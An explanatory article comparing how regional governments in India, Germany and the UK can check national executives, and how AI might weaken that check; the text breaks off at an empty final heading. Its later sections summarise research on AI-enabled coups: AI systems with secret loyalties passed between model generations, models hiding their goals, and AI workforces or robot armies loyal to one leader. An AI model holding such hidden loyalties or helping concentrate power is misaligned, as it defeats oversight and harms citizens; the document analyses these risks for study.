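# Regional governments as a check on national executives in India, Germany and the United Kingdom

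## How a regional government can restrain a national one

A regional government is an elected government below the national level, such as that of an Indian state or a German Land (plural Länder), or the Scottish Government in Edinburgh. It typically runs schools and hospitals, and often the police, and its leaders answer to their own voters. Since James Madison, who helped draft the United States constitution, people who design constitutions have hoped that regional governments would also restrain a national leader who tries to gather too much power. Scholars disagree about whether they do. AI also raises the question of whether regions could still restrain a national government that needed fewer people to do its work.

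Writers on the subject usually call the national government "the centre". They mean above all its executive, which is the president or prime minister and the ministries and agencies under them.

### Federation, unitary state and devolution

In a federation, the constitution divides power between two levels of government, and neither can take the other's powers by passing an ordinary law. International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that advises on constitutions, counts more than 25 federal countries. In a unitary state, all legal authority rests with the national institutions. A unitary state can still give its regions power through devolution, in which the national parliament sets up regional bodies by ordinary law, decides what they may do, and can legally take the power back. Bulmer (2017) notes in the primer *Federalism* that devolution therefore depends on a high degree of trust and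 goodwill.

India and Germany are federations. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, contains an "eternity clause" that protects the federal principle from amendment. In India, amendments to the division of powers need approval from the national parliament and half the state legislatures, and judges treat federalism as part of the constitution's "basic structure", which no amendment may destroy.

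The United Kingdom is a unitary state with devolution. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have had their own legislatures since the late 1990s, each with different powers, while England has none. Acts of the UK Parliament are the legal basis for all three. But under a political understanding called the Sewel convention, Parliament will not normally legislate on devolved matters without the devolved legislature's consent.

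A country's legal type is a guide to how hard it is for the centre to take power away from a region, but not to how much power the region has. Bulmer points out that Austria and Malaysia are federations and yet highly centralised, while Spain does not formally call itself a federation but some of its regions, such as the Basque Country, have extensive and well-protected autonomy. India is also an awkward case, because its national parliament can redraw a state's borders by ordinary law.

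### Executive aggrandizement and democratic backsliding

The threat that regional governments might check is more often a gradual weakening of institutions than a coup. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) found that classic coups, outright suspensions of the constitution by elected leaders and blatant election-day fraud had all become rarer since the Cold War, while executive aggrandizement had become more common. Bermeo uses this term for a process in which an elected executive weakens the institutions that constrain it one at a time, through votes, decrees and court rulings that are lawful or look lawful.

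Turkey is one of Bermeo's main examples. In 2010 Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, then prime minister, won a referendum that gave the president power to name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than three thousand judges had lost their posts. Voters or their elected representatives had approved each change, so Erdoğan could present it as the people's will. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, saw clear signs of the same pattern in the United States during Donald Trump's second presidency.

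Democratic backsliding means a measurable decline in the quality of a democracy, whether or not the country becomes an autocracy. Executive aggrandizement and coups are two ways it can happen.

### What a region can do

Some regional governments vote on national laws. Germany's federal chamber, the Bundesrat, consists of members of the Land governments. The Basic Law requires the Bundesrat's consent for some federal laws, including any that fixes administrative procedure and leaves the Länder no room to depart from it. Most federations have an upper house, but few fill it with members of the regional governments, and a senator elected by a region's voters may ignore the region's governor.

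Regional governments can also restrain a national one through administration, because regional staff carry out national leaders' policies and can decline to do so. *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective* (2024), a comparison of the United States, Brazil, Venezuela and India, describes how most Brazilian governors imposed Covid-19 restrictions against the wishes of President Jair Bolsonaro. It also describes how Brad Raffensperger, the Republican in charge of Georgia's elections, refused to "find" the 11,780 votes that Donald Trump needed there to overturn the 2020 result.

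Whether a regional government can refuse to carry out national policy depends mostly on who employs the officials involved. *Federalism for the Worst Case* (Landau, Wiseman and Wiseman, 2020) traces the strength of American states to their separate personnel, resources and chains of command. The president cannot appoint or remove state officials, and under the anti-commandeering doctrine the federal government cannot force them to work on its behalf. In Germany, by contrast, the Länder have a duty to execute federal laws under federal oversight, so a Land that flatly refuses is breaking the law, while an American state that refuses often is not. A Land's lawful discretion lies more in how it executes those laws.

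Command of the police matters most when a leader wants to use force, or wants the police to stand aside while supporters use it. Brazil's governors control the military police, the state forces that keep public order. In 2021, as President Bolsonaro tried to weaken that control, 25 of the 27 governors declared that they would keep those forces within constitutional limits. Some officers still joined pro-Bolsonaro rallies illegally. Officers may not be loyal to the governors who formally command them, though few police joined the protests after Bolsonaro lost in 2022.

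Regional governments can also sue the national government. In 1961, after Hamburg and Hesse sued, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's plan for a national television company under federal control. Such lawsuits depend on independent judges, and aspiring autocrats tend to attack the courts early.

Lastly, regional office helps sustain an opposition party that has lost nationally by giving it jobs to fill, budgets to spend and a record to point to. South Africa's Democratic Alliance governed the Western Cape while the African National Congress was winning large national majorities. In Brazil, João Doria aligned himself with Bolsonaro's campaign in 2018, became governor of São Paulo, and by 2021 was widely discussed as a rival for the presidency.

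These powers restrain a national government only if somebody in office wants to use them. *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective* argues that federalism works as a guardrail only if regions have substantial powers and enough of those regions are run by people independent of the national leader. After Brazil's 2018 elections, 13 of the 27 governors were Bolsonaro's allies, eight belonged to the opposition and six were unaligned. Doria's break with Bolsonaro shows that a count by party on election night can understate how independent governors are.

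### What the centre can do in return

The most direct way for a national government to counter a regional one is to dismiss it. In India, Article 356 of the constitution lets the centre take over a state's government, a step known as President's Rule. Most federations have some power of intervention, and Bulmer gives a good reason for it: a democratic federation can hardly function with a dictatorship as a member, and the centre must be able to protect citizens' rights in every region. But the centre could also use the power against opponents who are neither dictatorial nor violating anyone's rights. Brazil's constitution limits this risk by forbidding constitutional amendments during a federal intervention, so a president cannot take over hostile states and amend the constitution while they are under federal control.

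Article 37 of Germany's Basic Law provides for *Bundeszwang*, or federal coercion. If a Land fails in its federal duties, the federal government may take the steps necessary to make it comply, but only with the consent of the Bundesrat, so other Land governments must agree. No federal government has ever used this power, as Meiertöns (2026) notes in *Bundeszwang im Verfassungsschutzverbund*.

Federal coercion under Article 37 of the Basic Law came back into discussion in September 2026, when the far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) won 43.8% of the vote in the eastern Land of Saxony-Anhalt. Chancellor Friedrich Merz said the federal government would make sure the Basic Law was upheld there, which hpd's *Bundeszwang gegen ein AfD-regiertes Bundesland?* took as an allusion to Article 37. In early December the AfD's candidate for premier was still three votes short of a majority in the Land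 parliament, according to *So läuft die Ministerpräsidentenwahl in Sachsen-Anhalt ab* (Kissmann 2026). An AfD interior minister would control the Land's domestic intelligence office, the situation Meiertöns examines.

In Saxony-Anhalt, the concern is that a regional government will threaten the constitution, and the national government is promising to defend it. Regional autonomy protects whoever holds regional office. Landau and colleagues concede this about the United States, where state control of elections also helped sustain Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation and disenfranchisement in the South.

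A national government that cannot dismiss a regional government, or would rather not be seen doing so, may bypass it by doing the work with national staff or by paying people and local bodies directly. For example, the UK's Internal Market Act of 2020 lets ministers in London spend money in devolved areas without going through the devolved governments.

National governments can also use money to put pressure on regions. *Can federalism constrain authoritarianism?*, a summary of work by the legal scholar James Gardner, argues that regions that depend on conditional or discretionary grants are badly placed to resist, whatever their formal powers. A regional government that needs national money for its hospitals, for example, will hesitate to take the national government to court.

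The centre can also change the law. Bermeo describes how President Rafael Correa of Ecuador recentralised powers to weaken conservative opponents in the city of Guayaquil, and how President Viktor Yanukovych of Ukraine engineered a return to an older constitution that let him hire and fire governors. The counter-powers are therefore hard to assess one by one, because a leader who has no power of dismissal may be able to change the law to gain it. Such a change is much harder in Germany than in the United Kingdom, where a simple majority in Parliament is legally enough.

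### Preventing, delaying and exposing

A region that resists the national government can block an action, delay it, or expose it to public scrutiny without delaying it. People who argue about whether federalism "works" are often thinking of different outcomes.

The strongest claim for a regional government's influence is that it prevented the national executive from doing something, and this is also the hardest to establish. The court ruling plainly stopped Adenauer's television company. But an executive that loses on one measure can try another, so a region may prevent a particular act but only slow the larger project.

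Landau and colleagues mainly claim that American federalism can delay a president. They accept that a determined president with support in Congress would probably succeed in the end, but argue that the opposition may regroup or the president may lose an election in the meantime. If they are right, the length of a delay matters less than what happens during it. A three-month delay may be decisive just before a national vote but nearly worthless just after one. A delay can also help the central government if it uses the time to fill seats on the court that will hear the case.

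Exposure means making an act visible to people who might respond to it. *Can federalism constrain authoritarianism?* argues that even when regional institutions fail to block a policy, their resistance can signal to audiences at home and abroad that democracy is in decline. This signal matters more against executive aggrandizement than against a coup, because aggrandizement proceeds by small legal steps that are harder to notice. Bermeo observes that defending democracy is particularly difficult when the situation is fluid and ill-defined. A region that refuses to cooperate may force the centre to do something conspicuous, such as dismissing an elected government. Exposure restrains the executive only if voters, judges or members of the ruling party act on what they see.

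### The AI-empowered executive

An AI-empowered executive is a national executive that uses AI to do work that once required the cooperation of many officials, police officers or soldiers, and no longer needs that cooperation. The work might be deciding benefit claims, checking tax returns, watching camera footage or matching names across databases. Giving clerks a chatbot does not make an executive AI-empowered if the clerks still handle the cases and could refuse to. The term covers scrupulous governments as well as aspiring autocrats. It applies to each task separately, so an executive might become AI-empowered in tax collection years before policing, or might never become so in policing.

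### India, Germany and the United Kingdom compared

| | India | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis of regional power | Federal constitution; changes to the division of powers need the approval of half the state legislatures | Basic Law; no amendment may abolish the federal principle | Acts of the UK Parliament, which Parliament can amend or repeal |
| Who runs the police | The states; the centre has its own armed police and investigators | The Länder; the centre has a Federal Police for borders and railways, and a criminal investigation office | Devolved bodies in Scotland and Northern Ireland; policing in Wales remains a Westminster matter |
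| Regional role in national lawmaking | State assemblies elect most of the upper house (Rajya Sabha); state governments have no vote | Land governments vote in the Bundesrat, whose consent many laws need | No vote; the Sewel convention calls for consent on devolved matters, but courts do not enforce it |
| Centre's power of dismissal | President's Rule under Article 356; Parliament must approve it within two months | No express power to dismiss; federal coercion under Article 37 needs the Bundesrat's consent | No standing power; Parliament can suspend a devolved government by Act, and ministers in London have governed Northern Ireland in this way ("direct rule") |

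## Views on whether regional governments stop a would-be autocrat

A regional government with legal powers like those in the table may still not oppose the national government, and it may lose if it does. Some scholars think that dividing power between two levels of government makes an autocracy harder to build. Others expect this only where regions are strong and enough regional leaders are independent of the national leader. Still others doubt that regions make much difference in the long run, and some of these scholars think an autocrat can even use them.

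### Federalism protects

James Madison, in *The Federalist 51* (1788), assumes that people in power will seek more of it and that written limits alone will not stop them. Elections are the main control on a government, but Madison wanted further precautions. He proposed to give officials the legal means to resist one another and a personal reason to do so, so that ambition would "counteract ambition". On this reasoning, a governor who wants to keep the powers of the office will defend them, whether or not he or she cares much about liberty.

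A federation divides power between national and state governments and then among the branches of each, whereas a unitary republic can divide it only among the legislature, the executive and the courts. Madison called the federal arrangement a "double security" for the people's rights. According to *Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, the designers of West Germany's constitution after 1945 believed that a federal division of power was crucial to keep the country from falling back into dictatorship.

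Madison also warned about the states in his essay, because he thought a majority could oppress a minority more easily in a small society, where fewer interests compete. If Rhode Island left the union, he predicted, its majorities would abuse their power so often that the same factions would soon call for a power independent of the people. He therefore relied on the size and variety of the union to guard against local majorities, even as he expected the states to check the national government.

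The political scientist Jenna Bednar has developed a modern version of Madison's case. In her book *The Robust Federation*, she argues that a federation's safeguards are each imperfect and insufficient alone, but that together they make up for one another's weaknesses. In the book's chapter *Redundancy*, Bednar (2012) explains that governments can exploit the federation if a safeguard reacts too rarely, and that they grow frustrated with the whole arrangement if it punishes too often.

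Several institutions are more likely to catch an abuse of power than one. Suppose a court, an upper house and a group of state governments would each miss a given abuse three times in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss it less than 3% of the time. But if one party controls all three, they will tend to miss the same abuses, and the extra safeguards add much less.

Bednar argues that an autocrat needs institutions, parties and the public to line up behind a single authority. Federalism makes this harder because it multiplies the centres of power, creates more points where someone can veto a decision, and sustains publics with different views. The University of Michigan's public policy school, where Bednar teaches, reported the argument in *Can federalism help overcome polarization?* (2026). She added that in a crisis a country draws on the trust and tolerance it has built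 up in ordinary times.

Bednar (2026) says in *The 'Double Security' of Democracy* that federalism complements other safeguards but does not itself drive American politics towards democratic outcomes. Bednar adds that it can also help racism persist in government.

### How regions can help opponents act together

According to the Ford School's *The Self-Defense of American Democracy*, Bednar also draws on Madison's idea that resistance by the states would sound an alarm and turn the public against a tyrant. Such an alarm is of little use unless people respond to it together. Barry Weingast's *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997) treats the restraint of rulers as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler may be able to survive opposition from any one group but not from all of them at once. Each group then has reason to hold back unless it expects the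 others to join in, and the ruler can attack one group while rewarding the rest.

Weingast argues that limits on power last only if they are self-enforcing, meaning that the ruler has an interest in respecting them. Rulers have that interest when they expect citizens to unite against violations, but citizens can unite only if they roughly agree on what counts as a violation.

Rui de Figueiredo and Weingast applied this idea to federations in *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, drafted in 1997 and published in 2005. In their model, a constitution can help regions coordinate by setting limits on the centre that every region can see. The regions can then cooperate with the centre while it respects those limits and withhold their cooperation together if it breaks them. A few dozen governments, each with a leader and a staff, should find it easier to coordinate than millions of separate citizens would.

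It may still be difficult. The simplest version of the model has no central government, only *n* regions that each decide whether to pay a cost of 1 towards a shared good such as defence. Each payment produces a total benefit of θ, which is more than 1 but less than *n*, and all the regions share it equally. A region therefore gets back less than it pays in, and would do better for the moment by leaving the cost to others. It will keep paying only if it expects the others to stop cooperating once it cheats, and if it cares enough about the future. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a region gives to the next period compared with this one. As long as θδ is below 1, the largest group that can keep cooperating is

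*n\** = θ(1 − δ) / (1 − θδ)

With θ at 1.5 and δ at 0.6, the limit is six regions. If δ falls to 0.5, it is three.

De Figueiredo and Weingast use this result to explain why regions might want a central government, but joint resistance to the centre has a similar structure. Every region gains if the centre backs down, while those that resist lose grants or face lawsuits. A governor who needs next year's grant has a short horizon, like a region with a low δ. A fuller version of the model also predicts that the centre will treat some regions better than others, which gives the favoured regions a reason not to join the resistance.

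Landau and colleagues argue that American federalism slows down anyone who tries to capture the courts, police forces and election offices, because these are spread across many states with different interests. But having many regions with different interests also makes it harder to unite them against a would-be autocrat.

The main reply to Madison is that he wrote before modern political parties existed. A governor from the president's party may have more to gain from the president's success than from defending the state's powers. Landau and colleagues accept that such states may be useless as a check, but point out that states run by the other party have strong incentives to watch the federal government. Party competition can therefore create the ambition Madison was counting on, but only in some states.

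Another difficulty is that would-be autocrats gather power in small steps. Bednar (2012) observes in *The Safeguards of Federalism* that retaliation between governments is too damaging to be a good deterrent to minor transgressions. A regional government may reasonably decide each time that the latest step isn't worth a constitutional crisis, until it can no longer resist.

### Federalism protects under two conditions

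*Federalism and Democratic Backsliding in Comparative Perspective*, by Robert Kaufman, Daniel Kelemen and Burcu Kolcak, argues that Madison was right about some federations at some times. It gives separate arguments for its two conditions, which are that regions have strong powers and that enough of them have independent governments.

Kaufman and colleagues focus on regional powers over courts, elections, law enforcement and public services, though they do not think any one of these is likely to be decisive. A regional government with none of them can object to what the centre does, but it cannot withhold much that the centre needs. If regional courts hear election disputes, a leader who has packed the national courts still has other judges to win over. If regions run elections, a leader who wants a false result must find willing officials in many places. A regional police force can protect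 an opposition rally that national forces would rather break up. Control of public services gives an opposition budgets and jobs that sustain it.

The second condition is that opposition parties, or members of the ruling party who are independent of its leader, control a substantial number of regions. This is necessary because even a governor with all of these powers will seldom use them against an ally. The number of regions needed depends on a country's rules for elections and lawmaking. In India, the opposition could block some constitutional amendments by holding enough state legislatures. A leader trying to overturn a close election may need help from only a few regions, so the check then depends on who runs them. Members of the ruling party also become less likely to rebel as politics polarises and voters care more about keeping the other side out.

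Kaufman and colleagues' own statistics show no general link between federalism and backsliding, which is consistent with a theory in which protection is uncommon. One weakness of the theory is that a would-be autocrat can undermine its two conditions by winning regional elections or taking away regional powers, so a country that meets both when a leader is elected may meet neither ten years later.

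The theory's other weakness is that it sets no threshold for how much authority is sufficient or how many regions are a substantial number, so after a democracy fails it is easy to conclude that a condition was missing. Testing the theory fairly would require judging the conditions before knowing the outcome. The theory would be in doubt if a leader easily overrode many strong, opposition-run regions.

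### Federalism does not protect, or helps the autocrat

James Gardner's work concentrates on a later stage, when the centre has already turned authoritarian and the question is whether democracy can survive in the regions. In *Federalism and the Limits of Subnational Political Heterogeneity* (2021), he drew on federal theory and on the methods by which ancient and early modern empires controlled their territories. He concluded that the outcome depends on many details, but that three tendencies work against the regions:

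1. Autocrats generally tolerate regional autonomy only in matters they do not care about, and today there may be few of those.
2. Autocracies tighten their controls as they become established, so successful opposition becomes less likely over time.
3. The tactics most likely to protect a region's autonomy are largely incompatible with liberal democracy.

A governor might avoid interference from the national government by delivering a large vote for the national leader, but a region where the governor can deliver the vote is no longer very democratic.

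Gardner (2026), in *Can Federalism Protect Subnational Liberal Democracy from Central Authoritarianism?*, finds no theoretical basis for predicting how backsliding at the centre will affect democracy in the regions. He does find theoretical grounds to expect escalating conflict when the two levels disagree about basic political commitments. In practice, regions often resist, and authoritarian centres tend to punish and suppress them. Gardner thinks the most likely result, in federal and unitary states alike, is some kind of competitive authoritarianism, in which the opposition can contest elections but on terms heavily tilted against it. He does not rule out successful resistance in particular cases, and says firmer conclusions need more research.

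Gardner's explanation also includes parties. In *Democratic Backsliding in Federal States* (2025), he argues that a party that is strong at both the national and regional levels can carry authoritarian methods from the centre into the regions.

Gardner is closer to Landau and colleagues than the titles of their articles suggest. In an interview with Gulan (2026), a Kurdish news outlet, he accepted that federalism may delay the spread of authoritarianism, but he did not think it an effective "ultimate defense". He suggested that the need to look democratic slows autocrats most, if anything does, and that this need has nothing to do with federalism. One could answer that regions strengthen this constraint, because an autocrat who removes an elected governor will struggle to look democratic.

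In *Federalism as a Tool of Autocratic Consolidation* (June 2026), Nicholas Aroney, Renato Costa and Bruno Santos Cunha argue that federal institutions can help an autocrat. They think federalism moderates a crisis only if regions have substantial self-government, the governments can coordinate, and the country has a federal society and culture. They define a federal culture as a shared belief that power legitimately belongs to more than one government.

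Those who doubt that regional governments stop autocrats cite Russia as their clearest example of a leader using federal institutions for his own ends. The 1993 constitution gave the regions a chamber of parliament and set out their share of powers. Vladimir Putin kept this structure but turned governors into agents of the centre. Russia ended direct elections for governors in 2004 and restored them in 2012 with a "municipal filter" that screens candidates for loyalty. The Kremlin judges governors by the turnout and vote shares they deliver. In March 2022, shortly after the invasion of Ukraine, Putin made them responsible for "socio-economic stability", including retail prices, mobilisation and support for soldiers' families. Governors take the blame for hardship caused by a war that only the Kremlin controls.

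Putin may not have needed a federation for any of this, since a president of a unitary state can also appoint local officials and blame them. De Figueiredo, Michael McFaul and Weingast offer an explanation other than a missing federal culture. In *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia*, they argue that when the centre is too strong, it extracts more from the regions, until they no longer benefit from keeping to the federal bargain. Their explanation is more useful to people who design constitutions, because they can change incentives more easily than beliefs.

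Ethiopia's regional system failed in a different way. The 1995 constitution drew regions along ethnic lines and gave a chamber of ethnic representatives the sole authority to interpret it. For almost three decades, a single ruling coalition settled disputes internally. After it broke up in 2018, no party to a dispute could trust the chamber to be impartial. About a million people died in the war in Tigray from 2020 to 2022, according to Aroney and colleagues. Powerful regions are dangerous if nobody can settle their disputes with the centre, and most arguments for strong regions assume a court that both sides will obey.

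### Authoritarian regions inside democracies

Critics have long objected that autonomy also protects bad regional governments. The political scientist William Riker wrote in 1964 that "if in the United States one disapproves of racism, one should disapprove of federalism". He had in mind the Jim Crow South, an authoritarian enclave inside a democracy.

Edward Gibson (2005), in *Boundary Control*, explains how such enclaves survive. A regional strongman is usually more powerful than the local opposition but weaker than the national government and parties, so he tries to keep conflicts local, while the opposition tries to bring in national allies. National leaders, even democrats, often prefer to stay out because the strongman supplies them with votes and legislators. In Gibson's account, a country's return to democracy could even strengthen its regional autocrats, as the centre reduced its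 control over the regions and national parties looked for regional allies.

Carlos and Mercedes Juárez, a couple, dominated politics in the Argentine province of Santiago del Estero for decades. After two young women were murdered in cases linked to the local elite and the security forces, protests drew national attention. In April 2004 President Néstor Kirchner used the federal power of intervention to remove the Juárezes, which ended authoritarian rule in the province. An autocrat might use the same power against opposition governors.

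Authoritarian enclaves are a serious drawback of regional autonomy, but regions may still be able to restrain the centre. Kaufman and colleagues, following Bednar, call it ironic that the strength that lets some regions shelter authoritarian rule may also help others resist a national autocrat. The greatest danger is a national autocrat whose allies run the enclaves. Protect Democracy's *How did we get here* notes that the United States is unusual in giving states control over key democratic institutions, including the drawing of electoral districts. A state government allied with the president could use that control to help the president's party keep its majority in Congress.

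Gibson's argument also applies to a regional government in conflict with an autocrat at the centre. The regional government is now the weaker side, so it has reason to widen the dispute by bringing in courts, other regions and the national press.

### The facts in dispute

Gardner, like Landau and colleagues, accepts that regions may delay an autocrat and that the delay may not last. Much of the disagreement is over whether the delay is likely to matter, which depends on whether the leader still has to face an election he or she could lose.

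Gardner's pessimism also rests on the assumption that the central government can punish regions without too much damage to itself. That depends on whether it can lawfully dismiss a regional government or cut off its money, and on how judges and voters react when it does.

Another question is how often regional politicians break with a national leader from their own side, as João Doria did in Brazil. The Russian government screens out people who might do so.

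Scholars also disagree about the facts in Brazil. Kaufman and colleagues think powerful governors helped to contain Bolsonaro. Aroney and colleagues think the states function largely as administrative units of the central government, and that the Supreme Federal Court has seldom resisted centralising emergency measures. They acknowledge that the court upheld governors' right to impose health restrictions during the pandemic, but are unsure whether this was a change of direction or resistance to Bolsonaro in particular.

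Finally, Gibson points out that national governments rely on regional ones to keep order, deliver votes and provide services. A regional government can constrain the centre by refusing to cooperate, but AI might weaken this check by giving the centre another way to get the work done.

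## Views on what AI would change

Writers on AI and political power disagree about how much work a national government could hand over to AI, and how soon. Some expect AI to free a leader from needing other people's cooperation at all. Others think more modest technology would be enough to expand powers that national executives already hold. Still others expect safeguards to adapt, or institutions to change too slowly for AI to overturn them within a few years. These writers mostly discuss national institutions, often American ones, so applying their arguments to regional governments requires some inference.

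### AI could remove the need for cooperation

Even dictators need soldiers to follow their orders, civil servants to run their policies and workers to keep the economy going. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from this dependence. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published the paper.

The next premise is that people sometimes use this dependence to restrain a leader. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points to officials and soldiers who refuse clearly unlawful or undemocratic orders, or carry them out as slowly as they can. In South Korea in 2024, several military commanders refused orders after the president declared martial law, and Forethought thinks this probably prevented something much worse. A leader's need for supporters can also be a restraint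 before anyone refuses an order. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a podcast interview from August 2025, Davidson says that leaders who rely on a broad coalition must give it a justification it can accept, which makes it hard to grab power too openly.

This check doesn't require federalism, since South Korea is a unitary state and its commanders worked for the national government. A federation adds officials whom the national leader cannot dismiss, such as Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger.

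The argument depends on AI being able to do these people's jobs. *AI-Enabled Coups* assumes systems that outperform the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and robots that can replace soldiers. It describes three dangers that would follow.

One concern is an AI workforce openly loyal to a leader. A popular president might install AI systems across the government and require them to put presidential directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Officials could resign in protest, but the work would go on without them. Forethought is especially worried about bodies that exist to check the executive, such as electoral commissions. In the armed forces, a president could argue that robots should obey the commander-in-chief as soldiers do. American soldiers are also loyal to the constitution, but Davidson told AXRP he was not confident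 that the constitution, read line by line, would rule out an army of robots loyal to the president.

AI systems might also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve an institution while working for someone else. Researchers have already built simple models that hide their goals until they can act on them. Forethought thinks executives at a leading AI company would be best placed to create secret loyalties on a large scale. They could have one generation of systems pass the loyalty on to the next, until armies and ministries were using the compromised models. A head of state has less need for secrecy, because he or she can openly claim that the government's AI ought to obey the head of state.

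The remaining danger is exclusive access, where a few people control AI much more capable than anyone else's. They could use it to plan political strategy, break into military networks or search a constitution for legal weaknesses.

It is easier to dispute that a leader would get the chance to deploy such systems than that they would be dangerous. Forethought expects military competition and crises to push governments into using AI before the safeguards are ready. It also argues that a plotter would not need to automate the whole army. In 1967, sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin. Davidson explains cases like this with Naunihal Singh's argument in *Seizing Power* that soldiers mostly want to be on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince each unit that the others have already accepted the coup, for example by seizing a radio station and announcing victory.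 A coup might succeed if a tenth of an automated army obeyed the plotters and the rest did nothing. Davidson guessed that the United States has about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup, a figure he called "very made up".

The main text of *AI-Enabled Coups* does not name regional governments among the checks on a leader. If its argument is right, regional governments would lose the influence they gain from doing work the national government needs. Regional officials could still refuse to process benefit claims, for example, but this would matter less if national software could process them. But AI would not remove regional governments' legal powers. A German chancellor could not use it to cast the Länder's votes in the Bundesrat or to withdraw a lawsuit that Hamburg had filed. To do either, the chancellor would have to defy the constitution openly and have enough force to avoid being stopped.

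Regional governments may also be better placed than other opponents of a coup to use AI. In an AXRP interview, Daniel Filan asked Davidson about opponents using their own AI to resist. Davidson answered that the government would control the equipment, and an outsider's AI could offer advice but would have no legal authority to act. A regional government has both equipment and legal authority, and in India and Germany it has its own police. It could also announce that a coup had not succeeded, which would make it harder for the plotters to persuade others that resistance was over.

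Secret loyalties in AI systems could undermine this advantage, because regional governments would probably buy their AI from the same few companies as the national government. A state might formally command its police while somebody else controlled the software they relied on. Even if the regional systems were trustworthy, a national government with exclusive access to much better AI could find gaps in a grant agreement, or prepare a series of lawsuits, faster than a regional government could respond.

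### AI could enlarge powers that executives already hold

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota and former Justice Department lawyer, argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) that AI available now or within a few years could greatly strengthen an American president, and that current constitutional law would mostly allow it. Of the five mechanisms he describes, four extend what a president can do, and the fifth gives the president more control over the officials who do it.

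Rozenshtein begins with emergency powers, which US presidents draw partly from the constitution and partly from Congress. Judges usually defer to presidents who use them. He argues that these powers were tolerable because wars and crises eventually ended. If hostile states can use AI to attack power grids and banks continually, the emergency may become permanent, and monitoring systems installed after one attack will still be running when the next one comes. By his count, though, more than 40 national emergencies are already in force in the United States, so the expectation that emergencies end was a weak limit even before AI.

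He uses the term "perfect enforcement" for pursuing every violation of a law. Governments have never had the staff to do this, so prosecutors and agencies choose their cases and can show mercy. With AI, a president might identify every foreigner who had overstayed a visa and automatically start proceedings against each one. Legislators often set harsh penalties expecting officials to ignore minor cases, so total enforcement would make the law more severe than they intended.

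A president could fill public debate with the government's own messages, a tactic called information dominance. American courts have held that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, doesn't restrict what the government says. AI makes it cheap to send every citizen a different message, so during a scandal the government could drown out a congressional investigation without censoring anyone.

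Secrecy makes opaque AI systems even harder to oversee. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks uses the term "double black box" for AI that nobody can fully explain, used by agencies whose work is classified. In one of Rozenshtein's scenarios, an American system detects an intrusion into the electricity grid and disables the attacker's military networks within three minutes. The president learns of the response afterwards, at breakfast, and congressional leaders learn of it from the news.

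The fifth mechanism is central control of officials. Nearly three million people work in the US executive branch, far more than a president can supervise. Harry Truman predicted that his successor Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, would give orders from the Oval Office and "nothing will happen". An AI model trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts could check every memo against what the president would probably want. In Executive Functions' *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a conversation with the legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, Rozenshtein imagines an "oracle" of this kind that officials must consult before they act. Routine decisions would be the easiest place to start. For instance, a model could score every asylum application as strictly or as leniently as the White House chose.

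Goldsmith objected that a president's preferences may be unstable, and that an oracle with a ready answer leaves officials little room to learn from new facts or from one another. Goldsmith was also very sceptical that the US government could build such a system within three to five years. Rozenshtein replied that AI would only have to follow the president more closely than human officials do, and that even a 10% increase in executive power would matter a great deal.

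This narrower claim is easier to defend than the most dramatic parts of the lecture, because most of the lecture's scenarios are hypothetical and one of its real examples is uncertain. Rozenshtein told his audience that the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body in the second Trump administration, had used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to its emails, but he told Goldsmith that he didn't know how far that effort had got.

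Rozenshtein also said that somebody could make a version of his argument about any government, because every ruler has to work through subordinates. He did not work it out for parliamentary systems such as those of India, Germany and the United Kingdom. By inference, much of the technology would be just as useful to a prime minister, but several of the legal arguments are peculiar to the United States:

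| Mechanism | What would probably carry over to a parliamentary system | What is specific to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency powers | Repeated AI-enabled attacks could justify lasting emergency measures, and a prime minister with a majority can ask parliament for new powers | The president's claim to emergency powers that come directly from the constitution |
| Perfect enforcement | A government that enforces a law itself could check every case instead of a sample | The argument that the president's duty to execute the laws faithfully permits, or even requires, total enforcement |
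| Information dominance | Cheap messages tailored to each citizen | The courts' view that the First Amendment does not limit government speech |
| Secrecy around opaque systems | Official secrecy, and a parliamentary majority that may not want to embarrass its own government | The president's powers as commander-in-chief, and American judges' habit of deferring to them |
| Central control of officials | The difficulty of supervising a large civil service, which AI could reduce | The theory that all executive power belongs to one person |

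AI could replace officials who stall, but not the members of parliament whose votes a prime minister needs to stay in office. In a coalition, ministers from other parties run some departments and would be unlikely to accept software trained on the prime minister's preferences. But a prime minister with a large, obedient majority can pass laws that a president might never get through Congress, and so may have less need for creative legal arguments.

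Rozenshtein's lecture does not discuss American states as a check on the president. When he told Goldsmith where the oracle might be most useful, he mentioned a county but then set it aside as "a state position". That distinction limits his fifth mechanism, because a president could make federal employees consult an oracle, but the anti-commandeering doctrine would stop the White House from requiring state employees to do the same. A German chancellor might likewise gain complete control of the federal ministries and still need the Länder to carry out most federal laws.

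The other four mechanisms could affect regional governments more directly. A permanent emergency would give the centre a lasting reason to override them. Secrecy would make it harder for them to sue, since they cannot challenge operations they don't know about. Information dominance would weaken their ability to expose the centre's actions, because voters might never notice a state government's warning among millions of official messages.

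AI law enforcement could be most dangerous for regional politicians if it were selective. Rozenshtein imagines a system that treats every violation alike, whereas Forethought worries about a leader who uses AI to enforce the law against political opponents. A system that could detect every breach of tax or campaign finance law would find some by governors, their staff and their donors. The national executive could then choose which breaches to prosecute.

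### Safeguards could adapt

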